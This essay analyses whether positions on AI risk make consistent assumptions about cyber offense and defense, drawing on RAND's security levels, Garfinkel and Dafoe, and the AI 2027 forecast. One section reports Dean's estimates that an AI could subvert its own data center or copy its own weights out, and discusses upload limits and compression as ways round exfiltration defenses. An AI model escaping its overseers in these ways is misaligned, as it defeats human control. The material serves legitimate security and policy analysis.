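# Conflicting cyber assumptions within single positions on AI risk

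## What are the cyber assumptions inside positions on AI risk?

A position on artificial intelligence (AI) risk is one author's or organization's combined claims about what threatens people and what would protect them. Most positions describe a threat from AI, such as systems that hack power grids or help a terrorist make a pathogen. They also propose a remedy, such as keeping the most capable AI systems out of the wrong hands, or a treaty that caps how many chips a country may use to train them. Both the threat and the remedy depend on computer security. An author who fears AI hackers believes that computers are easy to break into, but the same author's plan to keep AI systems out of the wrong hands needs at least some computers to be very hard to break into. A position's cyber assumptions are its beliefs about who can break into what, and an author may leave them unstated.

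### What there is to steal

A thief can steal an AI model like those behind today's chatbots by copying a file. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief also avoids the monitoring that developers can do when customers use a model through their websites. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that models people run on their own machines are much harder to monitor. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably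 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press accounts of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French developer Mistral in 2024.

Exfiltration means copying data out of the system that holds it, as when an employee leaves with a model's weights on a portable drive. An outsider or the AI itself could also do the copying. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps the defender somewhat. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed a thief would have to copy two terabytes a month. That is roughly six megabits a second, which a home broadband line can carry, but a defender can look for such a steady stream or throttle it.

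People who speak of "stealing AI" often mean both model weights and the techniques for building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel, covers the theft of techniques. A technique may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation or for a visitor to glimpse on a screen. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique improves every model he trains afterward, if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Dean thought that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to obtain important insights from a leading American company. The argument that "secrets will leak" may therefore be right about techniques and wrong about weights.

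AI chips are the specialized processors that train and run these models. A single chip would have needed an estimated several thousand years to train GPT-4. Large models also tend to run in commercial data centers, as NTIA noted, because few other places have enough chips. Some remedies rely on the fact that nobody can copy a chip over a network. They call for chip tracking, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are through records, inspection or functions built into the chip. Chip tracking involves a cyber assumption too, because the records are stored on computers and the built-in functions are code that an attacker might alter.

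### How attackers get in, and who has the advantage

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to respond. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, for example, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems remained vulnerable long after a fix existed. RAND concluded from cases like this that a capable attacker probably holds several unreported flaws at any given time.

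Finding flaws in source code used to require rare skill. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, after the AI developer Anthropic announced its model Mythos, said that current language models excel at this task. An earlier post there, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argued that if AI reduces the skill, money and time an attack requires, average criminals gain abilities that only experts had.

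Whether this makes the world's computers less safe depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. If stopping a $10,000 attack on a hospital takes $1 million of protection, the balance there favors the attacker. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stressed that the balance differs between pairs of attackers and defenders and depends on their aims and technology. "Offense wins" is therefore a generalization about many separate contests, some of which may favor the defender.

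Withers thought that attackers have long had a structural advantage, since a defender must protect everything and an attacker need succeed only once, but that AI had helped defenders on balance up to 2025 by letting them watch more systems and respond faster. He gave several reasons why this could change. For example, if the best AI hacking tool is expensive to run, a defender may not be able to afford to run it over all its systems to find the weak spots first, while an attacker can use it on one promising part of them. The Mythos post on Schneier's blog instead predicted that autonomous AI hacking will not produce a permanent asymmetry between offense and defense, partly because defenders can find, verify and patch some flaws automatically.

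### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND's 2024 report provides a scale for this, which much of the later debate has borrowed. It sorts attacks on AI developers into five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class each should stop.

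| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
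| OC4 | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

The budgets understate what states can do, because an agency that has spent decades building tools and access pays only the extra cost of using them again. RAND therefore warned that the full price of developing or buying an attack is a poor guide to what the attack costs a state. In RAND's illustration, a way into a common web browser costs $500,000 to develop or buy, but a state that already has one can use it in several operations, each for much less than that. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so a developer's chance of facing the strongest attacker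 depends on how much that attacker wants that developer's model.

RAND also asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. Their combined estimate of the chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day was at most 20 percent for an amateur, 60 to 80 percent for a criminal syndicate, and more than 80 percent for a state agency. RAND put the chance of successful bribery at 60 to 80 percent for OC3 and above 80 percent for OC5. An armed break-in was out of reach for everyone below OC4, and the strongest states had a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding at one. These figures are rough centers of expert opinion from 2024. They describe one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and success means getting closer to the weights, not obtaining them. Because the methods differ so much, an AI that easily finds software flaws would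 change the zero-day figures a great deal but the break-in figures hardly at all.

Each security level costs much more than the last. At SL2, a developer mostly applies good industry practice throughout and keeps the model weights on servers, not employees' laptops. SL3 adds protection against insiders. The developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, restricts those who still can to software that resists copying, and sets up two independent layers of defense. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,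 appeared in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), reporting on expert discussions that January, described many AI labs whose security was still closer to that of a university or a start-up.

RAND defines the higher security levels less firmly. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching class of attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of that class), while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about whether even that was achievable or necessary. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Later authors have also changed the definitions. Dean counts a level as reached only if the developer has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months,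 which is stricter and easier to check than RAND's wording. Two authors who both write "SL5" may therefore mean different degrees of protection.

The scale leaves out an AI system that tries to copy its own weights, because RAND described the attacker classes by number of people, money and time. Dean treats that case separately, as self-exfiltration. When comparing positions, it helps to count such a system as its own attacker class, alongside criminals and states, because several threat halves are about this case.

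### Two halves, two assumptions

Dean's forecast is a useful example because he dates both the threat and the remedy. In his scenario, AI systems reach superhuman skill at hacking in 2027. Early that year, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American company whose security is then at about SL3. This threat assumes that a strong state can break into a leading AI company. The remedy follows within months. The American government steps in, the company cuts off most of its staff from sensitive work, and both countries need about twelve months to climb from SL3 to SL5, with China getting there somewhat before the United States in late 2027. This remedy assumes that the strongest states can no longer steal the weights, even though AI systems are by then better hackers than any human.

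Withers's position is less dramatic but has the same structure. He warns that AI may come to favor attackers. His remedies include better information security at AI developers and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The first works only if a company can protect its own systems even if attackers are gaining in general, and the second only if the government can find out where chips go.

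Neither author is thereby inconsistent. Two cyber assumptions can sound opposed and still both be true, if they concern different attackers, targets, aims or dates. A burglar who can open any house in the street may still fail at the bank. But the distinction has to be there, and somebody has to have evidence for it. Four pairings of threat and remedy, or of hope and fear, come up often enough to deserve examination:

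1. AI systems will be able to hack almost anything, yet developers can keep model weights secret and governments can track chips and monitor a treaty.
2. States can sabotage their rivals' AI projects, and so deter a race to superintelligence (the idea that its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM), yet each state can keep its own AI secrets safe.
3. Defenders will come out ahead as AI improves, yet foreign states will steal the weights of the leading models.
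4. Attack will become superhuman, yet the people and systems under attack will go on defending themselves with roughly ordinary means.

A plan can fail because of the same assumption that made it seem necessary. A government might keep a powerful model secret because it believes the model could break into any network. If it is right, and a rival builds a comparable model, the rival can break into the network that holds the secret. If it is wrong, and well-defended networks can keep such a model out, the secret may be safe, but so may the power grid, and the case for secrecy was weaker than it looked. Either way, the plan depends on a belief about computer security that the public argument may never have mentioned. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations urges companies to keep a written register of the security assumptions behind their use of AI, and to review it every year for assumptions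 that have lapsed. A national strategy would benefit from the same practice, perhaps even more, because RAND expected some SL5 measures to take years to put in place. A government that discovers during a crisis that it was counting on those measures will not have time to implement them.

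## How can a contradiction be told from a sound distinction?

Suppose an essayist writes that by 2028 AI systems will be able to break into any computer network, and ten pages later recommends that the government keep the weights of the strongest systems secret. The two statements sound opposed. But she might have meant that criminals using AI could get into any ordinary company's network by 2028, while a specially built government network would keep them out. Whether she has contradicted herself depends on details she left out, so a fair test has to recover them before it compares anything. It takes four steps:

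1. Find both claims in the same author's own words, with any conditions she attached.
2. Write out each claim with its attacker, target, aim (to copy, alter or disable something), date and standard of success (whether the defender must prevent an attack, delay it or only detect it).
3. See whether the cases overlap, meaning that some attack falls under both claims and the claims disagree about how it ends.
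4. If no attack falls under both, ask what evidence supports the difference that separates them.

If the two claims apply to overlapping cases, they cannot both be true, and the position contains a contradiction. If the cases differ in a way that would remove the conflict, the distinction is supported when there is evidence for that difference and unsupported when the evidence is missing or weak. An unsupported distinction may still turn out to be true, but a plan that depends on one is risky.

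Taken literally, the essayist's claims come out like this:

| Detail | Threat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone with the strongest AI systems | Foreign intelligence agencies, which will have such systems too |
| Target | Any network | The network that holds the weights |
| Aim | Copy, alter or disable | Copy |
| Date | From 2028 | From 2028 |
| Standard of success | The attacker gets what it wants | No copy ever leaves |

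Both of the essayist's claims apply to a foreign agency that tries to copy the weights in 2030. She contradicts herself because the threat she describes implies that the agency can succeed, while her remedy works only if it fails. The contradiction comes mostly from the word "any", since a claim about any network covers every network a remedy could rely on. If she wrote "most networks without special protection" instead, the claims would no longer overlap. She would then need evidence that special protection can stop an agency whose AI systems are as good as her own government's.

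Authors often leave out some of these details. A reader can supply them in whatever way makes the position consistent, and usually should, but the resulting distinction is the reader's guess and needs evidence like any other.

### Two claims, one author

The exact words matter because a paraphrase easily drops the condition that kept a claim consistent. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Valeriano (2017) quoted her as writing that leaders were "unlikely to focus on costs" and asked what they did focus on. In her *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton pointed out that she had answered him in the rest of the sentence. She had explained there that cost was unlikely to be the main concern of the governments involved because they valued Iran's nuclear program far more than the cost of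 attacking or defending it.

Hedges get lost in the same way. In a 2025 post on autonomous hacking at Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned that AI attack tools "threaten to tip the scales completely". They then described four stages by which defenders might catch up, ending with organizations whose AI finds and patches flaws without waiting for the software's maker. They called all four stages speculation. Someone who quoted only the warning would wrongly record a forecast that attackers will win.

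A worse mistake is to combine one person's fear with another person's remedy. "AI safety people think AI will hack everything, and they want to lock up the weights" may describe a researcher who believes the first half and an official who believes the second, which is not a contradiction unless someone holds both views. Similarly, the Center for a New American Security, which published the report by Withers, takes no institutional positions and attributes each publication to its authors alone, so two of its reports by different people do not add up to one position. A company's official safety policy, however, does commit the company.

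This error is also easy to make with surveys of the literature. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. One list includes the argument that attackers need only one success, and the other includes the argument that they must penetrate all defenses. Lohn did not set out to defend or refute these arguments, so a critic who quoted both as his opinion would wrongly accuse him of contradicting himself.

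Composites can still matter in practice. If a government adopts both the researcher's forecast and the official's remedy, the test applies to its policy, even though neither adviser was inconsistent.

### Why the details change the answer

Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, described a growing consensus among American military leaders and policymakers that offense has the advantage in cyberspace. Slayton objected, as Withers later did, that the balance differs between pairs of opponents, and in her reply to Valeriano she called it "a dyadic, not systemic, variable". She argued that it depends mainly on how skillfully each side manages complicated technology and how complicated each side's goal is. She counted benefits as well as costs, because a state that wants something badly enough will accept a high cost to get it.

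Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, a computer worm designed by the United States and Israel that struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. She estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. In the International Security policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she added that the worm set Iran's program back by less than three months. Much of the attackers' money went to intelligence. They had to know, for example, how the Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, which engineers generally do not record on a computer. She concluded that breaking into information systems is fairly cheap, while producing a precise physical effect is difficult and expensive.

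This is decent but limited evidence that the aim of an attack matters. Slayton herself stressed that the cost figures are rough, and Valeriano thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Cruder physical damage may be easier. Withers recalled that Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. Skilled labor made up most of the cost of Stuxnet on both sides, and AI could make such labor much cheaper, so a cost ratio from 2010 may be a poor guide to an attack in 2028.

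Stealing a model's weights means copying information, which is the kind of operation Slayton considered cheap. An author who fears that AI will wreck power stations, yet expects weights to stay secret, cannot use Stuxnet to explain the difference, because Stuxnet suggests that the power stations should be harder to attack. Her distinction holds only if the weights are guarded far better than the power stations.

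#### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

A simple model explains why better protection can make a large difference. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Earlier scholars had often described the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the ratio is 3 to 1, and $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio need not stay constant as spending grows. A wall along half of a border does little good, because an invader can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

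They applied the idea to zero-days. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, the attacker can expect to find *A* of them and the defender *D* of them, and each side searches at random. The attacker keeps only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither side looks for more flaws than exist. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

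| Flaws each side expects to find | Share the defender misses | Zero-days left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender benefits, having found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, an author can, without contradiction, fear a dangerous few years and expect defenders to do well afterward. A test for contradiction should therefore consider which period each claim covers. The Naval Postgraduate School, summarizing a paper on cyber strategy, likewise wrote that who has the advantage can be determined only for a particular context and period.

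The model also allows two targets to fare differently at the same time. If an attacker can find five of the ten flaws in any system, he can expect four zero-days against a hospital that has found two of its own flaws. Against an AI company that has found nine, he can expect about one for every two such systems he tries. So an author who thinks that AI will let attackers into most networks, but not the company's, needs no special assumption about cyberspace. She does need to show that the company can find and fix nearly all of its flaws before the attacker arrives.

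The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, although companies write new software all the time, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding to be ambiguous for this reason. They left phishing and other ways of tricking people to future work, and the formula does not include bribed employees. They also did not think that defense always wins in the end. In missile defense, for example, a ship probably cannot surround itself with enough interceptors to stop everything, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. More missiles on both sides would therefore keep helping the attacker.

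#### What counts as success

Garfinkel and Dafoe measured the attacker's advantage relative to a chosen level of success, and that choice can change which side has the advantage. In the earlier example, the company has found nine of its ten flaws. An attacker who is content with an expected half of a zero-day needs to find only five flaws, fewer than the company found. If he wants an expected one, he has to find all ten, and no amount of effort will give him an expected two. One author could therefore write that attackers will get into the company and another that they won't, with both relying on the same calculation.

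One zero-day may also not be enough to steal anything. Lohn observed that an attacker may have to get through a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and then move data past a system that looks for unusual activity. A mistake at any of these points can end the attack. There are exceptions, such as Heartbleed, a single flaw that let attackers read other users' private information. An author can therefore consistently claim that attackers will get in and that the weights will not get out, if the company can detect and expel intruders in time. But if the author needs the weights to stay secret for ten years, even a small yearly chance of theft adds up.

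Time constraints can also hinder attackers. Withers attributed the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly to the months of planning that sophisticated attacks require. A state that could disable a power grid given enough time may be unable to do so on the morning of an invasion, so a person can consistently claim the first ability and deny the second.

### What counts as evidence for a difference

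The best evidence for a sound distinction does not depend on how clever the attacker is. Lohn considered AI that surpasses the best human experts and noted that it would still face hard limits. No attacker can copy data faster than the connection carries it, and programmers can prove mathematically that certain software cannot be broken into. A distinction based on such limits can hold even if AI improves greatly. But the proofs assume that the hardware works as expected, and Lohn thought a very intelligent system would be more likely to find a way around such assumptions than to break the limits.

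Experience with human attackers provides weaker evidence. Lohn wrote that it is common wisdom that the best attackers will breach any target if they have enough time. He inferred that AI attackers at the level of human experts would often succeed even against equally expert AI defenders, but added that defenders using AI on a large scale might find and fix most flaws first. He concluded that the cyber domain is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will favor offense or defense. An author who appeals to "the offense-defense balance" as if experts had agreed on one has not yet supported a distinction.

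Measurements are hard to get. Valeriano suggested that researchers could estimate the chance of a successful attack from public breaches and war games. Slayton doubted it, because many victims keep quiet and successful intruders rarely reveal how many attempts failed first. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. He told her that the exercise did not collect this information and was too artificial to be a good source of data anyway. So the evidence for most distinctions in this debate will be partial, and a reasonable person may find that it supports a distinction for attacks by criminals but not for attacks by a major state.

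In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) asked whether releasing an AI system makes society as a whole safer or less safe. They chose this over the pairwise approach because a system's effects, they argued, spread far beyond any two opponents. The question is sensible for someone deciding whether to release a model, but the answer doesn't show whether a particular AI company's weights are secure, since society could become safer overall while a thief steals them. If an author's fear concerns society and her remedy concerns one company, she has to restate the fear as a claim about particular attackers before anyone can compare the two.

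### Checking the probabilities

Authors seldom claim to be certain, and a person may think two opposed outcomes are each fairly likely. Suppose the essayist gives an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to break any system by 2030, and a 60 percent chance that the weights will still be secret then. Each number might seem reasonable alone, but they add up to 140 percent, so there must be at least a 40 percent chance that both outcomes happen. If the weights would get out once AI could break any system, both can't happen, and her numbers are incoherent.

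When one claim rules out another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Her two add up to 1.4. If she weakens the first claim to "AI will be able to break most unhardened systems", it no longer rules out secret weights, and she can keep both numbers. The check is useful when data is scarce because it does not require good estimates, but for the same reason it cannot show that 60 percent is right.

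She might reply that being able to break in is not the same as doing it. Perhaps only her own government will have such an AI, or its rivals will not dare to use theirs. This is a fair answer, and it has a price that anyone can calculate. Let *p* be the probability that AI can break any system, and *r* the probability that the weights stay secret even so. The highest probability she can then give to secrecy is

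(1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*

With *p* at 0.8, the probability of secrecy can reach 0.6 only if *r* is at least 0.5. She must therefore believe that the weights have at least an even chance of staying secret even if AI can break into anything. Once she states that belief, readers can ask her to justify it.

Probability estimates can be consistent with each other and still support a bad plan. Someone can consistently believe that there is an 80 percent chance that AI can break any system and a 20 percent chance that model weights stay secret. But if the weights stay secret only in the futures where AI cannot break every system, a plan that relies on secrecy fails whenever the threat is real. Judging a remedy requires the probability that it works given that the threat is real, which authors rarely state.

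### Plans for more than one future

Opposed assumptions are harmless when an author is hedging against several possible futures. Lohn's survey describes a range of futures in which AI remains an unreliable assistant, becomes dependable enough to work alone, matches human experts or surpasses them, and in which the strongest systems stay in a few hands or spread to everyone. An author might recommend securing model weights in case a few organizations can control access, and manual controls for power stations in case they can't. These recommendations are consistent, although the first relies on strong computer security and the second prepares for its failure.

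The situation is different if both measures have to work. Suppose a government is considering whether to keep its own weights secret and whether to spy on the computers of a rival's AI project. There are two equally likely futures. In one, well-guarded networks usually keep intruders out, so secrecy has a 90 percent chance of success and spying has a 10 percent chance. In the other, they usually fail to, and the chances are reversed. Within each future, the two measures succeed or fail independently.

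| Future | Secrecy works | Spying works | At least one works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded networks hold | 90% | 10% | 91% | 9% |
| Guarded networks fall | 10% | 90% | 91% | 9% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 91% | 9% |

If the government only wants to avoid being overtaken, either measure may be enough, because secrecy would stop the rival from copying its model and spying would let the government copy the rival's. The chance that at least one works is 91 percent. If the government needs to keep its model away from terrorists and also to know what the rival is building, both measures have to work, and the chance of that is 9 percent. Each measure considered separately has a 50 percent chance of working, whichever goal the government has.

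The numbers change if both measures depend on guarded networks staying secure, as keeping weights secret and keeping reliable records of chip locations might. Each measure would still have a 50 percent chance of working, but the chance that both work would rise to 41 percent, and the chance that at least one works would drop to 59 percent. Measures meant as alternatives should therefore depend on different assumptions, and measures that must work together should depend on the same ones.

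Authors do not always say whether a measure is a hedge or a necessary part of their plan. A reader can usually tell by imagining that the measure has failed and asking whether the author would still expect the plan to succeed. If so, the measure was a hedge. If not, the plan needs every part to work in the same future, so the assumptions behind the parts must be true together.

A hedge can also weaken itself. A government may collect zero-days and keep them secret to spy on a rival's computers, but International Security warned that this leaves the same flaws open in the country's own infrastructure. Doing so might improve the government's chances of spying while lowering the 90 percent chance of secrecy it was counting on, which could leave it worse off. If, in the future where guarded networks hold, secrecy fell from 90 to 80 percent and spying rose from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that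 at least one works would drop from 91 to 84 percent.

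## If AI can hack almost anything, can model weights be kept secret?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the month-by-month story behind the forecast by Dean, one of its five authors. In it, AI systems become better hackers than any human, yet after the theft of Agent-2 nobody copies the leading American company's weights again. Readers can use Dean's forecast to check whether these two outcomes are compatible.

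### One theft, then none

The fictional company OpenBrain starts 2026 at SL2, which should stop individual professional hackers. By the middle of the year it has reached SL3, and Chinese intelligence agencies are planning to steal its weights. They think they can do it with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They decide to wait for a better model instead of stealing the current one, Agent-1, though they risk being locked out.

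In AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. An insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the thieves administrator access, and they extract the keys that protect the weights. They copy the file, which is about three terabytes, in pieces of roughly 100 gigabytes from about 25 servers. Each piece takes only a couple of minutes to transfer, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours. An AI that monitors the company's network traffic notices an unusual transfer, but China still gets the file.

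The White House then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and by May officials are satisfied that the weights are safe for now. Agent-3, which codes better than any human, appears in March, and Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, follows in September. China steals neither model, but it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy, whom the Americans catch in August.

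Dean measures AI hacking skill by a "hacking horizon". An AI with a horizon of five hours can complete half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five people five hours, at no greater cost. He also estimates the odds that an AI takes over the company's computers, and distinguishes three outcomes. Partial subversion means the AI can run unmonitored work, and people cannot regain control without shutting the machines down entirely. Full subversion means it controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it off, so people would have to alter the machines physically. Self-exfiltration means it copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

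| Dean's estimates for OpenBrain | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the leading model's weights | 4 TB | 8 TB | 10 TB | 8 TB | 5 TB |
| Security level for weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hacking horizon of its best AI | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Hacking horizon of China's best AI | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
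| Chance of partial subversion | under 1% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of full subversion | under 1% | under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of self-exfiltration | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

Dean called many of his predictions highly uncertain. For hacking, he extrapolated scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. He assumed that once AI solves all 40, hacking skill would grow along with the speed of AI research. For subversion, he started from a poll of ten people at a security workshop. Their combined answer was that an AI in an SL4 data center would need a horizon of about a year to take control of its own server or copy itself out.

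In the last column of the table, OpenBrain reaches SL5 in December 2027, so it should nearly always defeat the strongest state's attempt to steal the weights, yet its own AI has a 30 percent chance of copying itself out that month. Both can be true because the attackers differ. China's best AI has a fiftieth of the hacking horizon of OpenBrain's and starts from outside, whereas OpenBrain's AI is already inside and may have written most of the security software. Dean reasoned in the same way about China's data center. He thought skill alone would give the Chinese AI a 50 percent chance of copying itself out, but he lowered the figure to 10 percent because the center would have SL5 security. He therefore expects good security to cut a highly skilled AI's chance of escape by 80 percent, which is a large effect to claim without a test.

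### Breaking in and getting the file out

Stealing a password means copying a few bytes, while stealing model weights means copying terabytes, and *AI 2027* depends on this difference. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains how a company could use the difference by limiting how much data can physically leave the building that holds the weights. An attacker who controls every computer inside still can't send more than the limit allows. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Because a more skilled attacker faces the same limit, the distinction rests on the kind of hard limit that Lohn described.

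Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, which is an ordinary speed for a data center, the file is gone in 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The time shrinks in proportion to the file:

| Size of the file | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
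| 3 TB | 40 minutes | 2.8 days | 28 days |
| 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 100 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers. Agent-3's file is about 10 terabytes, and a similar theft would now take more than three months, which implies a limit of about 10 megabits a second. Dean counts this as SL4 for weights. At the same limit, stealing the three-terabyte copy of Agent-2 would have taken only four weeks.

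A limit delays a theft, and the value of the delay depends on whether anybody notices the thief. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any given day. A thief who needs *T* days then succeeds with a probability of (1 − *p*) raised to the power *T*. If the daily chance of detection is 5 percent, a 93-day theft succeeds less than one time in a hundred. At 1 percent it succeeds 39 percent of the time, and at 0.1 percent, the value that Brown and colleagues used, 91 percent. Three months is also a short delay in the story. Agent-3 remains OpenBrain's best model from March to September, so a thief who began in April and finished in July would still have the best model in the world for two months. Under Dean's definition of SL5, this would not be a failure, because the definition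 covers only thefts completed in under two months.

The limit also applies to the company's customers. Brown and colleagues estimated that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry that much text for 3.6 million users. Serving 100 million users would take about 280 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a 10-terabyte file in a little over three days.

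Redwood Research proposed compressing the answers. The company keeps copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected building. The strong model's answer leaves the building only as a record of where it differs from the weak model's predictions, and the weak model outside reconstructs the text. Predictable words take almost no data to send. If this reduced the data by a factor of 100, which the post's author considered plausible but very uncertain, the 100 million users would need less than 3 megabits a second, and a thief using the whole connection would need 11 months to steal the weights. The author, who claimed no expertise in security, gave a 25 percent chance that upload limits could stop every theft short of a physical break-in at low cost, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

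### Why China does not steal Agent-3

Some readers found it hard to believe that the scenario has only one theft. In an online discussion, one of them noted that China already has insiders who know how OpenBrain's systems work, and asked why it would not simply train its own model on the outputs of OpenBrain's, a method called distillation. One of the scenario's authors answered that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that leaving it out had been a toss-up. The author recalled two main reasons for the decision. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind, so the gain would not have justified the extra cost.

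The point about cost explains why this thief might not bother, but it doesn't show that the weights are secure. It would not apply to a terrorist group or a state that was far behind. It also weakens later in the story. By September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, and a two-month lead is enormous at that pace.

A participant who commented on a draft of the scenario thought China would probably have stolen the full weights again. They had become less optimistic about upload limits because developers were moving toward smaller models with more training after the initial stage, and because stronger compression seemed possible. But they still considered a single theft possible. AI progresses so fast in the scenario that there is time for only a few months-long operations before the end of 2027.

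The main weakness, which the scenario concedes in a footnote, is that upload limits alone give OpenBrain no guarantee against a top-priority state operation with a billion dollars and a thousand experts, which China could mount. American intelligence agencies are nevertheless confident that they would know in advance, because they are inspecting the data centers closely and their spies are on high alert. The remedy therefore relies on advance warning rather than on making theft impossible. Dean's own polling gives little support to the claim that the Americans would have that warning. Ten workshop participants estimated a 47 percent chance that the government would discover a 2027 theft within a month after it happened. In an earlier poll, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model before 2030.

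### Smaller copies

All of these times assume that the thief copies the file as it is, but he could compress it first. Companies already compress models by up to a factor of four to run them cheaply, and they stop there because heavier compression makes a model perform badly. A thief can compress the model further and repair the stolen copy with more training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

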